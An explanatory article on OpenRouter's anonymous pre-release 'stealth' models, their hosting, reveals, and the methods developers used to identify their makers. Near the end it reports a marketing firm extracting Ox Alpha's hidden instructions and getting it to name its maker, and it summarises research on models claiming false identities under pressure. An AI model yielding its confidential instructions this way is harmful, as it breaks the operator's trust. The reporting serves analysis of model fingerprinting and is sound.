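# Anonymous Pre-Release Models on OpenRouter, from Quasar Alpha Onward

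## What a stealth model is, and how Quasar Alpha began the practice

OpenRouter is an online service that gives software developers access to AI models from many companies through one interface. Since April 2025 it has also offered some models before their release, which it calls stealth models. They are free, have invented names, and are offered for a limited time. While they are available, neither OpenRouter nor the maker says who built them. The first two, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, turned out to be tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The makers of later ones include xAI and, in 2026, several Chinese laboratories.

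### How OpenRouter handles a request

Most AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. A developer who wants to use models from five companies would normally need five accounts and code for five somewhat different APIs. Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy founded OpenRouter in 2023 so that developers could use all these companies' models through a single API. Its income comes mainly from a commission, which is 5.5% of what customers on its standard paid plan spend on models, according to *OpenRouter* (Marks, 2026), a profile for the investment firm Contrary.

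Suppose a developer wants a model to find a bug in a file of code. The developer's program sends a request to OpenRouter's endpoint, the web address that accepts such requests. The request carries the developer's access key, the name of a model, the question and the text of the file. In the sample code in OpenRouter's *Optimus Alpha* (2025), the developer uses OpenAI's programming library, points it at OpenRouter's address and writes "openrouter/optimus-alpha" as the model name. To try a different model, the developer changes only that name.

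OpenRouter then chooses a provider, meaning a company whose computers run the model. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may have many providers at different prices. Unless the developer sets other rules, OpenRouter works in three steps:

1. It moves any provider with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the line.
2. It picks from the cheapest of the stable providers, with odds that fall with the square of the price. If one charges $1 per million tokens and another $2, the first gets about four requests for every one that goes to the second. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read and write and companies bill.)
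3. It keeps the remaining providers in reserve in case the first choice fails.

OpenRouter switches to a reserve provider automatically, but it switches to a different model only if the developer has named a substitute. Once a provider answers, OpenRouter converts the answer to the common format, returns it to the developer's program and charges the developer's account.

OpenRouter has little routing to do for a stealth model, because the model is free and requests go to the anonymous company that supplies it, called the stealth provider. OpenRouter is still useful to the maker as a middleman. Developers' programs communicate only with OpenRouter, so the maker can serve thousands of strangers without giving its name.

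It also offers a large audience. By August 2026 the service was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, across more than 400 models, for over 10 million developers and companies. OpenRouter (2026) gave these figures on 19 August, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe and promised to keep its name, product and plans. Stripe confirmed the deal but did not disclose a price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion in the New York Times and more than $8 billion in Axios. OpenRouter expected to close the sale "in the coming weeks", and Stripe (2026) announced its completion on 10 November.

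### Unreleased, anonymous, free and temporary

A stealth model on OpenRouter is an unreleased model that developers can use free for a limited time, under an invented name that hides its maker. The offer usually ends with a reveal, a public statement of which model the name stood for.

Other kinds of preview share some of these features, and OpenAI used two of them within a few months of the Quasar test.

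- **Invited alpha tests.** OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 to selected companies before its release. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, named six of them, including the coding company Windsurf, the legal publisher Thomson Reuters and the investment firm Carlyle. Another of the six, Qodo, compared the model with competitors on 200 real code changes and judged its review suggestions the best in 55% of cases. Testers like these know whose model they have and can report back in detail. But OpenAI chose them, whereas anyone with an OpenRouter account could use Quasar Alpha.
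- **Unnamed models on Arena.** Arena is a website where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Laboratories enter unreleased models there too, under code names. In this kind of voting the visitor cannot choose which models answer, and cannot plug one into a program of their own. On OpenRouter a developer picks the stealth model by name and can put it to work for days inside a coding tool.
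- **Named previews.** OpenAI had earlier offered GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", also partly to learn from developers, and also temporarily: on the day it launched GPT-4.1 it set 14 July 2025 as the date for switching the preview off. Everyone knew who had made GPT-4.5, though, and developers paid to use it.

Sonoma Sky Alpha, a stealth model from later in 2025, is a harder case because OpenRouter was not its only host. Vercel, a web hosting company, also offered it through its own gateway and listed the provider only as "Stealth". The first two features still apply because they depend on the maker. Whether xAI has released a model or put its name to it is the same on every gateway. But each gateway can set its own price and decide how its listing ends. Vercel kept the old name working after the reveal, and requests for Sonoma Sky Alpha now go to xAI's Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, at $0.20 per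 million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

"Temporary" has to apply to the free and anonymous offer, since the name can stay in use after the offer ends. It also seems better to apply "stealth" to the offer than to the software. If one gateway gave an anonymous model away and another charged for it, only the first offer would have all four features, even if the software were identical. A model is still a stealth model on OpenRouter if someone else also hosts it.

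### Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, April 2025

OpenRouter created its listing for Quasar Alpha on 2 April 2025. The listing, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha* (2025), described it as an all-purpose "cloaked model", the company's early term for a stealth model. The public announcement, OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025), followed on 3 April and put more emphasis on programming. It described Quasar Alpha as an early version of a coming model from "one of the model labs", optimized for coding. OpenRouter asked users to post feedback in a Discord thread and warned them that it and the laboratory would log everything they sent.

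Quasar Alpha's most striking specification was its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. It was one million tokens, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time. According to OpenAI, a million tokens is enough for more than eight copies of the entire codebase of React, a widely used library for building web pages.

OpenRouter also said that it had never before let all its users try a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) ahead of its public release. The claim covers only OpenRouter's own history. Laboratories had been showing unreleased models to outsiders for years, but now any OpenRouter user could build with one.

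Developers took up Quasar Alpha quickly. Within days it was first in OpenRouter's ranking of models for programming, and it stayed there for several days, Kilo Code's *Quasar Alpha* reported at the time. It also reached the top ten in five categories of use. Much of the traffic came from Roo Code and Cline, two free add-ons that let a model read and edit files in a programmer's editor. OpenRouter can identify such traffic because applications may include their name and web address in each request, which gets them listed in its public rankings. Kilo Code makes a rival add-on and was offering Quasar Alpha to its own users, so it had some stake in the model's popularity.

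The ranking is weaker evidence of quality than it might seem, because OpenRouter ranks models by tokens and coding tools send a great many of them. One request with 200,000 tokens of source code counts for as much as 200 requests of 1,000 tokens each. A free model with a million-token context window would probably have ranked high even if it had been mediocre. Kilo Code itself summed up the general opinion as solid, but short of the state of the art.

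Optimus Alpha arrived on 10 April, while Quasar Alpha was still available. In its second *“Stealth” model* notice (2025), OpenRouter described Optimus Alpha as "another general-purpose foundation model", meant for general tasks and "excellent for coding". Like Quasar Alpha, it was free and had a million-token context window. OpenRouter did not say how the two models were related.

Four days later, on 14 April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller and cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) stated the same day that both stealth models had been tests of the full-size GPT-4.1. Quasar Alpha had been up for twelve days.

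OpenRouter shut both free endpoints at once, and further requests for Quasar or Optimus returned a 404 ("not found") error. OpenRouter could have kept programs running by redirecting their requests to GPT-4.1, as Vercel later redirected requests for Sonoma, but it said it wanted to prevent unexpected costs. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A coding tool that sent 50,000 tokens with each request and got 1,000 back would have gone from costing nothing to costing about 11 cents a request, or $108 per thousand requests, before any discount for repeated input. Without a redirect, any program relying on a stealth model broke without notice unless its developer had named a substitute.

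### The model behind the names

The results OpenAI published at launch fit the users' verdict fairly well. GPT-4.1 was a clear improvement on GPT-4o, but on some kinds of programming it was still behind the company's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks, against 33.2% for GPT-4o and 41.0% for the reasoning model o1. (OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its systems. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%.) On a test of smaller code edits run by the makers of the coding tool Aider, GPT-4.1 got 52.9% and o1 got 61.7%.

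GPT-4.1 could find a single planted sentence anywhere in its million-token window, but it did much worse when it had to connect information scattered through a long text. In a test called Graphwalks, OpenAI gave the model a network of linked points and asked it to list those a given number of steps from a starting point. GPT-4.1 was right 61.7% of the time on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 19.0% of the time on longer ones. Developers who expected Quasar Alpha to reason over a whole codebase because it had a million-token window would have been disappointed.

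### What OpenAI said about the test

OpenAI's launch post thanked the developer community in general terms but did not mention OpenRouter, Quasar or Optimus. Michelle Pokrass, who led one of the teams that trained the model, discussed the testing the next day on a Latent Space podcast, *GPT 4.1* (2025). She said OpenAI had tested the model through OpenRouter to get as much feedback from developers as possible and make sure it worked well in real use. She called the feedback "super helpful" and said the names had no hidden meaning; the team just thought they were cool.

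She did not say what the feedback had changed. In the fullest account, Marks says OpenAI collected reactions to Quasar Alpha, refined the model, and released it again as Optimus Alpha to compare the response. This is plausible and would explain the two names, but Marks was writing for an investment firm more than a year later, and neither OpenAI nor OpenRouter described such a revision in its announcements. The two listings were eight days apart, which might be long enough to adjust a model in response to complaints, but OpenAI could just as well have had two checkpoints (saved states of a model during its development) ready from the start and wanted to see which one developers preferred.

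The changes between Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha are therefore undocumented, as is the relation of either to the finished product. OpenRouter called them "tests of" GPT-4.1, but that doesn't establish whether the model that went on sale on 14 April was identical to one of them or a third version that no OpenRouter user had tried.

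## The models that followed: Horizon, Sonoma and the previews of 2026

OpenRouter has hosted more than a dozen stealth models since Optimus Alpha. Most now have a known maker, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The best evidence is a statement by the maker, which knows exactly what it served. A note on OpenRouter's listing is nearly as good, because OpenRouter has to know which company receives the requests, though it relies on that company to say which model answers them. OpenRouter's staff know the same things, but a remark in a chat is less considered than a published note and harder to check later. Any other attribution is an inference from dates, names and the model's behaviour.

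### Horizon Alpha and Horizon Beta

OpenRouter listed Horizon Alpha on 30 July 2025 with a context window of 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of Quasar Alpha's. On 1 August it listed Horizon Beta, which had a context window of the same size. OpenRouter's *Horizon Beta* (2025) describes the newer model as "an improved version of Horizon Alpha". OpenRouter then withdrew Alpha, and its *Horizon Alpha* (2025) page now directs visitors to Beta. OpenRouter did not name a maker in either listing.

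Zhu (2025) tested Horizon Alpha the day after it appeared, in *Horizon Alpha Coding Evaluation*. In an update of 28 August, Zhu reported that "Alex from OpenRouter" had confirmed on the company's Discord server that the model was an "early checkpoint" in the GPT-5 family. Alex is presumably Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's co-founder, who would have known where the requests went. His message is good evidence that OpenAI made the model, but it is a chat message reported second-hand, on the blog of a company that sells a tool for comparing models.

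Even if the remark is right, Horizon Alpha was not necessarily the GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 7 August. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and they can let people use one while they continue training. The later stages of training shape much of what users notice about a model, including how it follows instructions, when it refuses and how it uses tools. Two checkpoints from the same training run can therefore give noticeably different answers.

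A laboratory can also change more than the parameters before release, such as the instructions sent with every request or how much the model reasons before it answers. "GPT-5 family" is a loose description because OpenAI released GPT-5 in several sizes, and Alex's remark, as Zhu reported it, does not show which size developers were using.

Zhu gave Horizon Alpha five coding tasks and rated it 7.5 out of 10 on average, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. Because the rating covers only one early checkpoint, it would be a mistake to apply it to GPT-5. Nobody can repeat the test now that OpenRouter has withdrawn the model.

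The case for Horizon Beta is weaker. Zhu's update covers only Alpha, so the link between Beta and OpenAI depends on OpenRouter's phrase "an improved version". If Alpha was an early GPT-5 and Beta was an improved Alpha, then Beta very probably came from OpenAI too. But the phrase could describe a later checkpoint, the same checkpoint with different settings, or a larger model from the same family, so any account of Beta's exact relation to GPT-5 is a guess.

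### Sonoma Sky, Sonoma Dusk and Sherlock

On 5 September 2025 OpenRouter listed two stealth models, Sonoma Sky Alpha and Sonoma Dusk Alpha. OpenRouter's *Sonoma Sky Alpha* (2025) describes the first as "maximally intelligent", and its *Sonoma Dusk Alpha* (2025) describes the second as "fast and intelligent". Both had a context window of two million tokens, twice Quasar Alpha's. They accepted images and could make parallel tool calls, which request several outside operations, such as a web search and a file lookup, in one step.

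OpenRouter has since added the same note to both listings, describing the models as "early test versions of Grok 4 Fast". The note does not name xAI, but Grok is the name of xAI's models, so xAI is almost certainly the maker. Vercel's redirect from Sonoma Sky to Grok 4 Fast Reasoning is some independent evidence for this.

The redirect may also explain why there were two models. xAI sells Grok 4 Fast both with and without reasoning. Sky may have been the version that reasons before answering and Dusk the one that answers immediately, which would fit OpenRouter's emphasis on Dusk's speed. OpenRouter has not said so in either listing. It did call both models early versions, so test results for Sonoma, like those for Horizon Alpha, may not hold for the finished product.

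xAI appears to have used OpenRouter again in November 2025, when it tested Grok 4.1 Fast under the name Sherlock Alpha.

### The previews of 2026

OpenRouter listed at least nine stealth models between February and November 2026.

| Stealth model | Listed in 2026 | Context window (tokens) | Identity | Best confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | – | Early version of Z.ai's GLM-5 | Note on listing |
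| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | 1 million | Early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | Statement by maker |
| Healer Alpha | 11 March | – | Possibly another Xiaomi model | Inference |
| Elephant Alpha | 13 April | 256,000 | Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI | Note on listing |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April | 1.05 million | No maker given in OpenRouter's description | – |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | 1.05 million | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | Statement by maker |
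| Union Alpha | 16 September | 262,000 | Pareto, from Unbiased | Note on listing |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September | 1 million | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Note on listing |
| Crouton Alpha | 3 November | 1.05 million | Still anonymous on 8 November | – |

Pony Alpha was the first of the nine. Hugging Face's article *GLM-5* dates the model's appearance to 6 February and presents it as the backstory of GLM-5. The fullest account of the spring reveals is *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). It reports that OpenRouter labelled Pony Alpha an early test version of GLM-5, that Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha as an early MiMo-V2-Pro, and that Elephant Alpha turned out to be Ling-2.6-flash. OpenRouter now gives these origins on all three listings.

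Hunter Alpha, which OpenRouter listed at one trillion parameters, was the largest of the spring models with a published size. Elephant Alpha had 100 billion, according to AI Engineer Programming's *Elephant Alpha* (2026), which also describes it as an "instant model" designed to be fast and use few tokens.

It is less clear who made Healer Alpha. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that it appeared on the same day as Hunter Alpha and that both were still anonymous a week later. Hunters and healers are stock characters in role-playing games, so the same people may well have chosen both names. Since Xiaomi made Hunter Alpha, it is the obvious candidate for Healer Alpha too. But the shared date and matching names are weak evidence, and Xiaomi's claim to Hunter Alpha doesn't extend to Healer Alpha.

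Even less information is available about Owl Alpha. OpenRouter described it as a model for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, and said it worked with Claude Code and other popular coding tools. At least six weeks after listing the model, the company still showed that description without naming the maker.

### Ox Alpha, from listing to reveal

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, was fully confirmed as the maker of Ox Alpha six days after the model appeared anonymously. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported. On 20 August, OpenRouter listed Ox Alpha as a reasoning model for coding and other long tasks that combine text with images. OpenCode, a coding tool, began offering it free the same day.

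The maker was still unknown on Saturday 22 August, when *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nobody knew whose servers the model was running on. By Monday, many developers suspected Z.ai because the model was technically similar to Z.ai's earlier ones, but 极客公园 noted that the company had not claimed it.

On Wednesday 26 August, Z.ai told Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new model in its GLM series and promised to publish the weights, or trained parameters, that night, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. Z.ai said the name came from *Niu Lai* ("Ox Comes"), a film recently released in China. Bloomberg dated the model's first appearance to the weekend, but OpenRouter dates it to the Thursday before. The model may have become widely known only at the weekend.

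Z.ai followed up the same day with a post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, which describes the new model as "Previously previewed as Ox Alpha". Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) covered the announcement the next day and added that, according to Z.ai, Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test. OpenRouter has since added the model's identity to the top of its listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026).

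Ox Alpha's identity is as well confirmed as any other stealth model's. Z.ai identified it both to a news agency and in public, and OpenRouter agrees. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode. A developer who saved answers from Ox Alpha can give the released model the same questions and compare the answers. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-4.1, so developers could make such a comparison only through OpenAI's own service.

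The wording of the reveals is not strong evidence of whether a model changed before release, because people use these phrases loosely. For example, SiliconANGLE writes that Z.ai ran GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha, while Yicai Global calls Pony Alpha an early version of GLM-5. OpenRouter calls Sonoma an early version of Grok 4 Fast but says that Ox Alpha was "revealed to be" GLM-5.3-Flash, which could imply that the two were identical. Z.ai had little time for major changes in the six days between listing and release, but it may still have made smaller ones.

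### Union, Space Bunny and Crouton

Two more stealth models appeared in September. OpenRouter listed Union Alpha on the 16th as a model for research, coding and agents. It accepted text and images. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* noted at launch that its maker had not disclosed its size, training methods or any benchmark results. Space Bunny Alpha followed a week later. Developers could adjust how much reasoning it did, and OpenRouter advertised it as very fast.

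OpenRouter has confirmed on its *Stealth* page, which collects these models, that Union Alpha was Pareto, from a company called Unbiased, and Space Bunny Alpha was MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It says the free period has ended for both and directs developers to the listings under the models' real names.

Space Bunny Alpha was still the newest entry on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page on 30 October. Crouton Alpha, a lightweight model for high-volume work, followed on 3 November. OpenRouter suggests pairing it with a stronger reasoning model that would make the plan and leave the individual steps to Crouton. Five days after listing it, OpenRouter still described the maker as anonymous.

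By this time OpenRouter had changed how it listed anonymous models. Up to Owl Alpha, it had listed them under its own name, as in "openrouter/horizon-alpha", which could give the impression that it had built them. It listed Ox Alpha and later models under "stealth" instead, and stated in Ox Alpha's description that OpenRouter "is not its developer, owner, or provider".

Some of these pages are out of date, however. On 5 November, OpenRouter's page of stealth models still described the maker of Ox Alpha as anonymous, ten weeks after Z.ai had told Bloomberg and announced on X that it had made the model. Makers can identify themselves elsewhere, and OpenRouter doesn't always update every page when they do, so a missing name on an OpenRouter page is poor evidence that a model's maker is still secret. This applies in particular to Horizon Beta and Owl Alpha.

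### From US to Chinese laboratories

Six of the nine stealth models in the table have a confirmed maker. Chinese companies made five of them (two by Z.ai and one each by Xiaomi, Ant Group and MiniMax), and Unbiased made the sixth, Pareto. In 2025 OpenAI made Quasar Alpha, Optimus Alpha and, based on evidence from Discord, Horizon Alpha, while xAI made the two Sonoma models. 极客公园 also counts NVIDIA among the earlier users of anonymous tests. Neither OpenAI nor xAI has a confirmed model in the table for 2026.

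The change looks real, but nine models is a small sample, and three of them have no confirmed maker. If Owl Alpha and Crouton Alpha both turned out to be American, the contrast between the two years would be much weaker. US laboratories can also test unreleased models elsewhere, including on Arena and in their own invited previews, so their absence from the table doesn't mean they have stopped testing before release.

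The evidence that Chinese companies have taken up the practice is better, because they have also used it outside OpenRouter. About four months before Ox Alpha, Alibaba anonymously entered a video model called HappyHorse in a public ranking run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model ranked first, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou, and Alibaba claimed it a few days later.

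## How users tried to identify the makers

Developers started guessing who had made Quasar Alpha as soon as OpenRouter announced it. Through OpenRouter, they could see only the model's answers and some technical data attached to them. But both contained fingerprints, traits that help identify a model's family or maker.

### How OpenRouter disguised Quasar Alpha

OpenRouter had about 24 hours to hide signs that Quasar Alpha came from OpenAI before the model went live, according to Roo Code's blog post *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). The post quotes Toven, a member of OpenRouter's staff. The quotes apparently come from Roo Code's *Office Hours* (2025), a question-and-answer session held two days after the model's maker was revealed.

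Toven said OpenRouter made two main changes. It altered the format of error messages, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs return errors with different fields. It also replaced the identifiers attached to answers, because OpenAI's begin with the recognizable prefix "chatcmpl-".

OpenRouter did not expect to hide the maker's identity from everyone. Toven said the team knew that "the nerdier people in the AI scene" would probably recognize how the model split text into tokens and called outside tools. Roo Code says the aim was to keep the secret for a two-week trial.

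### Identifiers and interface behaviour

Within days, Kilo Code published a list of clues that pointed to OpenAI. When a model asks a program to run a tool, such as a file search, the request includes an ID so that the program can match the result to the request. Quasar Alpha's tool-call IDs had OpenAI's format. The model also accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported. The details of individual requests included an upstream ID of the kind OpenAI uses, so OpenRouter had apparently changed the IDs in the messages but missed a copy elsewhere.

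Clues like these are more direct evidence of the software that serves a model than of the company that trained it. Many companies copy OpenAI's API format so that developers can switch to them easily, and Kilo Code acknowledged that someone might be "trying really hard" to mimic it. The upstream ID was probably the best of the three clues, because a company gains little compatibility by imitating an ID that few developers look at.

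Ox Alpha had similar leaks sixteen months later. According to The Next Web, the research firm CTGT found that it returned the same unusual error message about "incorrect role information" as GLM models hosted by Z.ai. It also had a maximum of 1.0 for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. This matched Z.ai's documented range, and CTGT thought it ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. That seems too strong, since any of them could set a lower limit for an anonymous test. The error message is stronger evidence, because another company would have to copy it deliberately or run the same software.

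### Tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, and tokenizers from different families often cut the same text differently. Users usually cannot see the tokens, but the API reports how many there were. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) explains how to tell tokenizers apart using this count. A developer sends "hello", then "hello elephant", and compares the two counts. If one tokenizer has a single token for "elephant" and another needs four, the count rises by one with the first and by four with the second. Hidden instructions add the same number of tokens to both requests, so they don't affect the difference.

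Two days after Pony Alpha appeared, davedean compared its token counts on 17 strings with those of four public tokenizers. GLM-4's matched on 16 strings, Qwen 2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each. The difference is clearer without the six easy strings, such as "Hello, world!", on which all four matched. On the other 11, GLM-4's matched ten times and the others at most five. For example, only GLM-4's split a 15-digit number into nine tokens, as Pony Alpha did.

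The one mismatch was a string of emoji, which took seven tokens with Pony Alpha and nine with GLM-4. davedean took this as a sign of an updated tokenizer, and therefore of a new GLM model. The conclusion was right, but the reasoning was a little too convenient, since a match would also have counted in favour of GLM. davedean acknowledged that the test could not distinguish GLM-5 from another new GLM model, so identifying it as GLM-5 depended on reports that GLM-5 was due that month.

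Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the method more systematically on 24 pairs of models available through OpenRouter. Chen sent 30 texts to both models in each pair and, for each text, subtracted one model's token count from the other's. A pair's score was the share of texts that produced the most common difference. If one model always reported ten more tokens than the other, the pair scored 1.

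The method perfectly separated related models from unrelated ones on the 12 pairs Chen used to set a passing score, but it did much worse on 12 new pairs. Six of the new pairs gave too little usable data, mostly because of rate limits or missing token counts. Among the other six, the method recognized only two of the four pairs from the same family and correctly rejected both unrelated pairs.

A mismatch in token counts is weak evidence against a model belonging to a particular family, because companies sometimes change the tokenizer, or the hidden text they wrap around a request, between related models. A near-perfect match is much better evidence that two models share a tokenizer, although Chen points out that a gateway such as OpenRouter could rewrite the counts.

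Quasar Alpha's trouble translating Chinese gave users a different kind of tokenizer clue. According to verseaitech, the problem resembled a known fault in o200k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Tokenizers give common phrases their own tokens. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes an MIT Technology Review article reporting that Chinese spam websites had polluted the data used to build o200k_base, so many of its Chinese tokens stand for phrases about gambling and pornography. If such a token is then rare in a model's training data, the model does not learn what it means and may produce something unrelated.

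A shared fault is more distinctive than a shared token count, but it still comes from the tokenizer. OpenAI has published o200k_base, so another company could have used it and inherited the same fault.

### Writing style

Some users also compared how models write. Kilo Code and verseaitech both mention a clustering analysis that grouped Quasar Alpha with OpenAI's models, and verseaitech adds that the model was especially close to GPT-4.5 Preview. Neither names the analyst or explains which features of the text the analysis compared, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result was.

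verseaitech does mention "bioinformatics tools", which suggests software for drawing family trees of species. A common method starts with a measure of the distance between every two items. It joins the closest two into a group, then joins the next closest items or groups, and continues until everything is in one tree. Biologists can use differences in DNA as the distance. For language models, an analyst could use differences in how often they choose particular words.

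There is good evidence that models have recognizable styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier was right about which model wrote an answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A classifier trained on answers with the words in random order was still right 88.9% of the time, so word choice alone reveals much of a model's style.

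But this classifier was trained on thousands of labelled answers from every model it had to recognize. A stealth model is new, so nobody has labelled examples of it. In a test closer to the real problem, Sun and colleagues left one model out of the training and checked which of the others the classifier assigned its answers to. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Someone who used this method on an anonymous Grok model would probably have named OpenAI as the maker.

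One possible reason is that companies train models on text written by other models. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used much shorter answers. Bruckner gave 165 models on OpenRouter ten simple tasks, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100, in four languages and usually 30 times each. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner measured the distance between two models' answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common), and assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour.

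This method gave the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It identified 83% of the GLM models and assigned no other models to that family. But it placed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and a large Ling-2.6 model from Inclusion AI near Alibaba's Qwen models. Xiaomi made Hunter Alpha and Inclusion AI made Elephant Alpha, so a user who relied on this method might have attributed both to Alibaba. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning users cannot switch off, such as Ox Alpha.

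Bruckner's method is better at checking a specific claim, such as whether an endpoint serves a model already on sale. With the threshold set to make both error rates equal, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. During a stealth test there is usually no released model to compare against, so users have to identify the model's family instead, which is harder. They also have only outputs to work from, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that this is less reliable than examining a model's parameters.

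The marketing company DEJAN tried a cheaper comparison of style on Ox Alpha. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* uses the normalized compression distance, which depends on how well two texts compress together:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the size of text x after compression, and xy is x and y joined. If y repeats many of x's phrases, the compressor can reuse them and the distance is small. DEJAN's nearest match for Ox Alpha was GLM, which was correct. But the method measures how similar texts are, so it has the same problem with models trained on each other's output.

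### Models' answers about who made them

Users can also ask a model who made it. Some reported that Quasar Alpha called itself ChatGPT or a model based on GPT-4. These answers correctly suggested OpenAI, but such answers are generally unreliable because a model can identify itself only from its training and the instructions it gets. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) makes this point in its discussion of models that name the wrong maker.

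Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, measured how often models claim a false identity under pressure. They tested 16 models with 12 prompts (nine for text-only models) that approached the question of identity indirectly, for instance through a story or a picture, with up to three follow-up questions. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It also varied a lot within families, falling, for example, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for its successor, K2.6. The prompts were meant to cause mistakes, so these rates are probably much higher than a plain question would produce.

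Makers can also tell a model how to answer questions about its identity. Ox Alpha had hidden instructions to call itself "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organization. DEJAN got the model to reveal these instructions and then, in a further exchange, to identify itself as GLM, made by Z.ai.

"I am GLM" is stronger evidence of a model's maker than Quasar Alpha's claim to be ChatGPT. In Krishna and Jain's tests, models that named the wrong maker most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so false claims to be ChatGPT are more common than false claims to be GLM. Still, another company's model could call itself GLM if it was trained on GLM's answers.

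A model's stated training cutoff, the date after which it has no training data, is even weaker evidence of who made it. The date may be wrong, and models from several companies may have similar cutoffs.

### Timing, rumours and wrong guesses

None of these clues can identify an unreleased model by name, so users also relied on news about what companies were planning to release. The user davedean correctly identified Pony Alpha this way, but others took it for Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek or Grok, according to the blog post *The Open-Source Model That Fooled Everyone*. For Quasar Alpha, AINews' *not much happened today* (2025) suggested either OpenAI's planned open-weight model or Meta's Llama 4, and some users later guessed a version of o4-mini. Those who correctly guessed that OpenAI had made Quasar Alpha still named the wrong model.

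Users correctly linked Horizon Alpha to OpenAI but misidentified the model. According to *Horizon Alpha Launch* (2025), an anonymous summary of the discussion on Discord, users hoped for GPT-5 before the model was available, and one took the delay as proof that OpenAI was behind it. Once they could try it, the model was fast but made basic mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Its system prompt mentioned the "GPT-4 family". Most users concluded that it was OpenAI's promised open-weight model.

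The next day Horizon Alpha was often slower and much better. In users' tests, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from below 50% to about 87%. Files describing two OpenAI open-weight models then leaked on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users concluded that they had been testing both.

The leak was genuine and showed that OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model, which users took as evidence that Horizon Alpha was that model. OpenAI did release open-weight models on 5 August, but if the later remark from OpenRouter's Alex is right, Horizon Alpha was an early checkpoint in the GPT-5 family. Users had correctly recognized OpenAI's tokenizer, but GPT-5 and the open-weight models used essentially the same one, so it could not show which of them Horizon Alpha was.

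Users also misidentified the maker of Hunter Alpha. Intelligibberish reported that they were split between DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-6, but Xiaomi had made it. Xiaomi was a less obvious candidate for a trillion-parameter model, so users may not have considered it.

### Weighing the evidence on Ox Alpha

Users disagreed more about who made Ox Alpha than about most of the other models. According to Constantin, the leading theory was Z.ai, partly because it had already tested GLM-5 anonymously, but an analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. Sizov (2026) reports in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* that the technology site Wccftech first favoured GLM, then added an update about MAI. Vague posts by Google employees led other users to suspect Gemini.

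On 24 August, two days before the reveal, CTGT published a stronger result. It had measured token counts on 11 probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji, and all 11 counts matched the GLM-5 tokenizer's.

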